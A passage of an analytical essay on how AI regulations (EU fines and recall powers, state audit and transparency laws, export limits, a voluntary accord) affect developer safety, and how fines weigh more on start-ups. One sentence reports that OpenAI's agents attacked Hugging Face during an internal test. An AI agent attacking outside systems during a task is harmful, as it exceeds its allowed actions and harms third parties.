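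Max von Thun argues that cheaper rivals threaten OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that price matters a lot to customers. If customers move to open-weight models from developers with poor safety grades, that reallocation will lower the industry's average safety. Skilled employees may be more willing than customers to choose a company for its safety, since they know more about the companies and many can find work elsewhere. Amodei's account of recruiting suggests this, but it is an anecdote without figures.

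### Which laws act on which channel

Most current rules for AI developers act on existing firms, and few move business or remove anyone from the market.

| Instrument | Main channel | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| EU fines | Within-firm change | Breaking the rules costs money |
| EU power to restrict or recall models | Exit, and entry of new models | A dangerous model loses the European market |
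| Illinois's audit law | Within-firm change | Auditors find problems that the developer then fixes |
| California's transparency law | Within-firm change and reallocation | Developers publish their safety frameworks, which buyers can compare |
| White House accord | Within-firm change | Signatories promise to accept outside auditors or evaluators |
| US limits on chip exports to China | Entry | Chinese developers have less computing power |

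The accord, which major American developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. A signatory that ignores it may embarrass itself but faces no penalty. Published audits could also move business between developers, but only if buyers read them and cared about the results.

Even the EU's maximum fines can be small relative to an AI developer's revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine in 2026 would have been $138 million, little more than one day's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when the company took in about $127 million a day. A developer that expected a safety delay to cost more than the fine might prefer to risk the fine.

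The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is a much stronger threat, since the company could lose all of the model's European revenue. It can also force a product's exit while leaving the company free to offer a safer one. But it applies only to models offered in Europe, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the EU and California rules, covers its released models but only some of the risks from models it uses internally.

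Amodei's legislative proposal would go further by letting regulators block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a model build its own successor without human involvement. These rules would apply before models were sold, which is when the most serious recent incidents happened. They would also require regulators who could judge a model's safety as well as its developer can, and the disputes over evaluators' access suggest that would be hard to arrange.

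### Adapt, leave or never start

So far, large developers have mostly adapted to the new laws. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how its existing practices align with European and Californian requirements. This is a modest reform, because much of the framework describes what the company already did. Documenting those practices is probably cheaper for a company of OpenAI's size than leaving Europe.

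A developer can also withdraw one product from one market. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-capable Llama models from the EU, saying that regulation there was too unpredictable. Europeans could not use the models, but Meta had already trained them and offered them elsewhere. Unlike closing a polluting factory, withdrawing a model from one market does not remove the source of harm. A law that only drives a developer out of Europe protects Europeans from some everyday harms but does little to prevent a catastrophe that could start anywhere.

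Fines, like fixed compliance costs, can weigh more on small firms. The EU's two limits on fines, €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, are equal for a developer with €500 million in turnover. A developer with €50 million in turnover could face the same €15 million fine, which is 30 percent of its turnover, so a start-up has more reason than a large company to comply or stay out of Europe.

Whether this deters safer entrants in particular depends on what the rules require. Suppose a law requires tests that cost €20 million a year. A careful start-up that would have spent €15 million on such tests anyway pays only €5 million more, while a careless one pays the full €20 million. The law therefore helps the careful start-up compete with the careless one. If the €20 million instead goes on paperwork that no developer would otherwise produce, the law raises both start-ups' costs equally and doesn't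 help the careful one compete. In both cases, the careful start-up may still find entry harder than it would without the law.

Lighter rules for small developers can reduce the problem. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, begins with cheap preliminary tests and adds more demanding measures as a model's capabilities grow. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the exemptions for old factories, this rule spares newcomers and burdens incumbents. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded developer that sells nothing until it has built superintelligence would stay below California's threshold throughout the riskiest part of its work.
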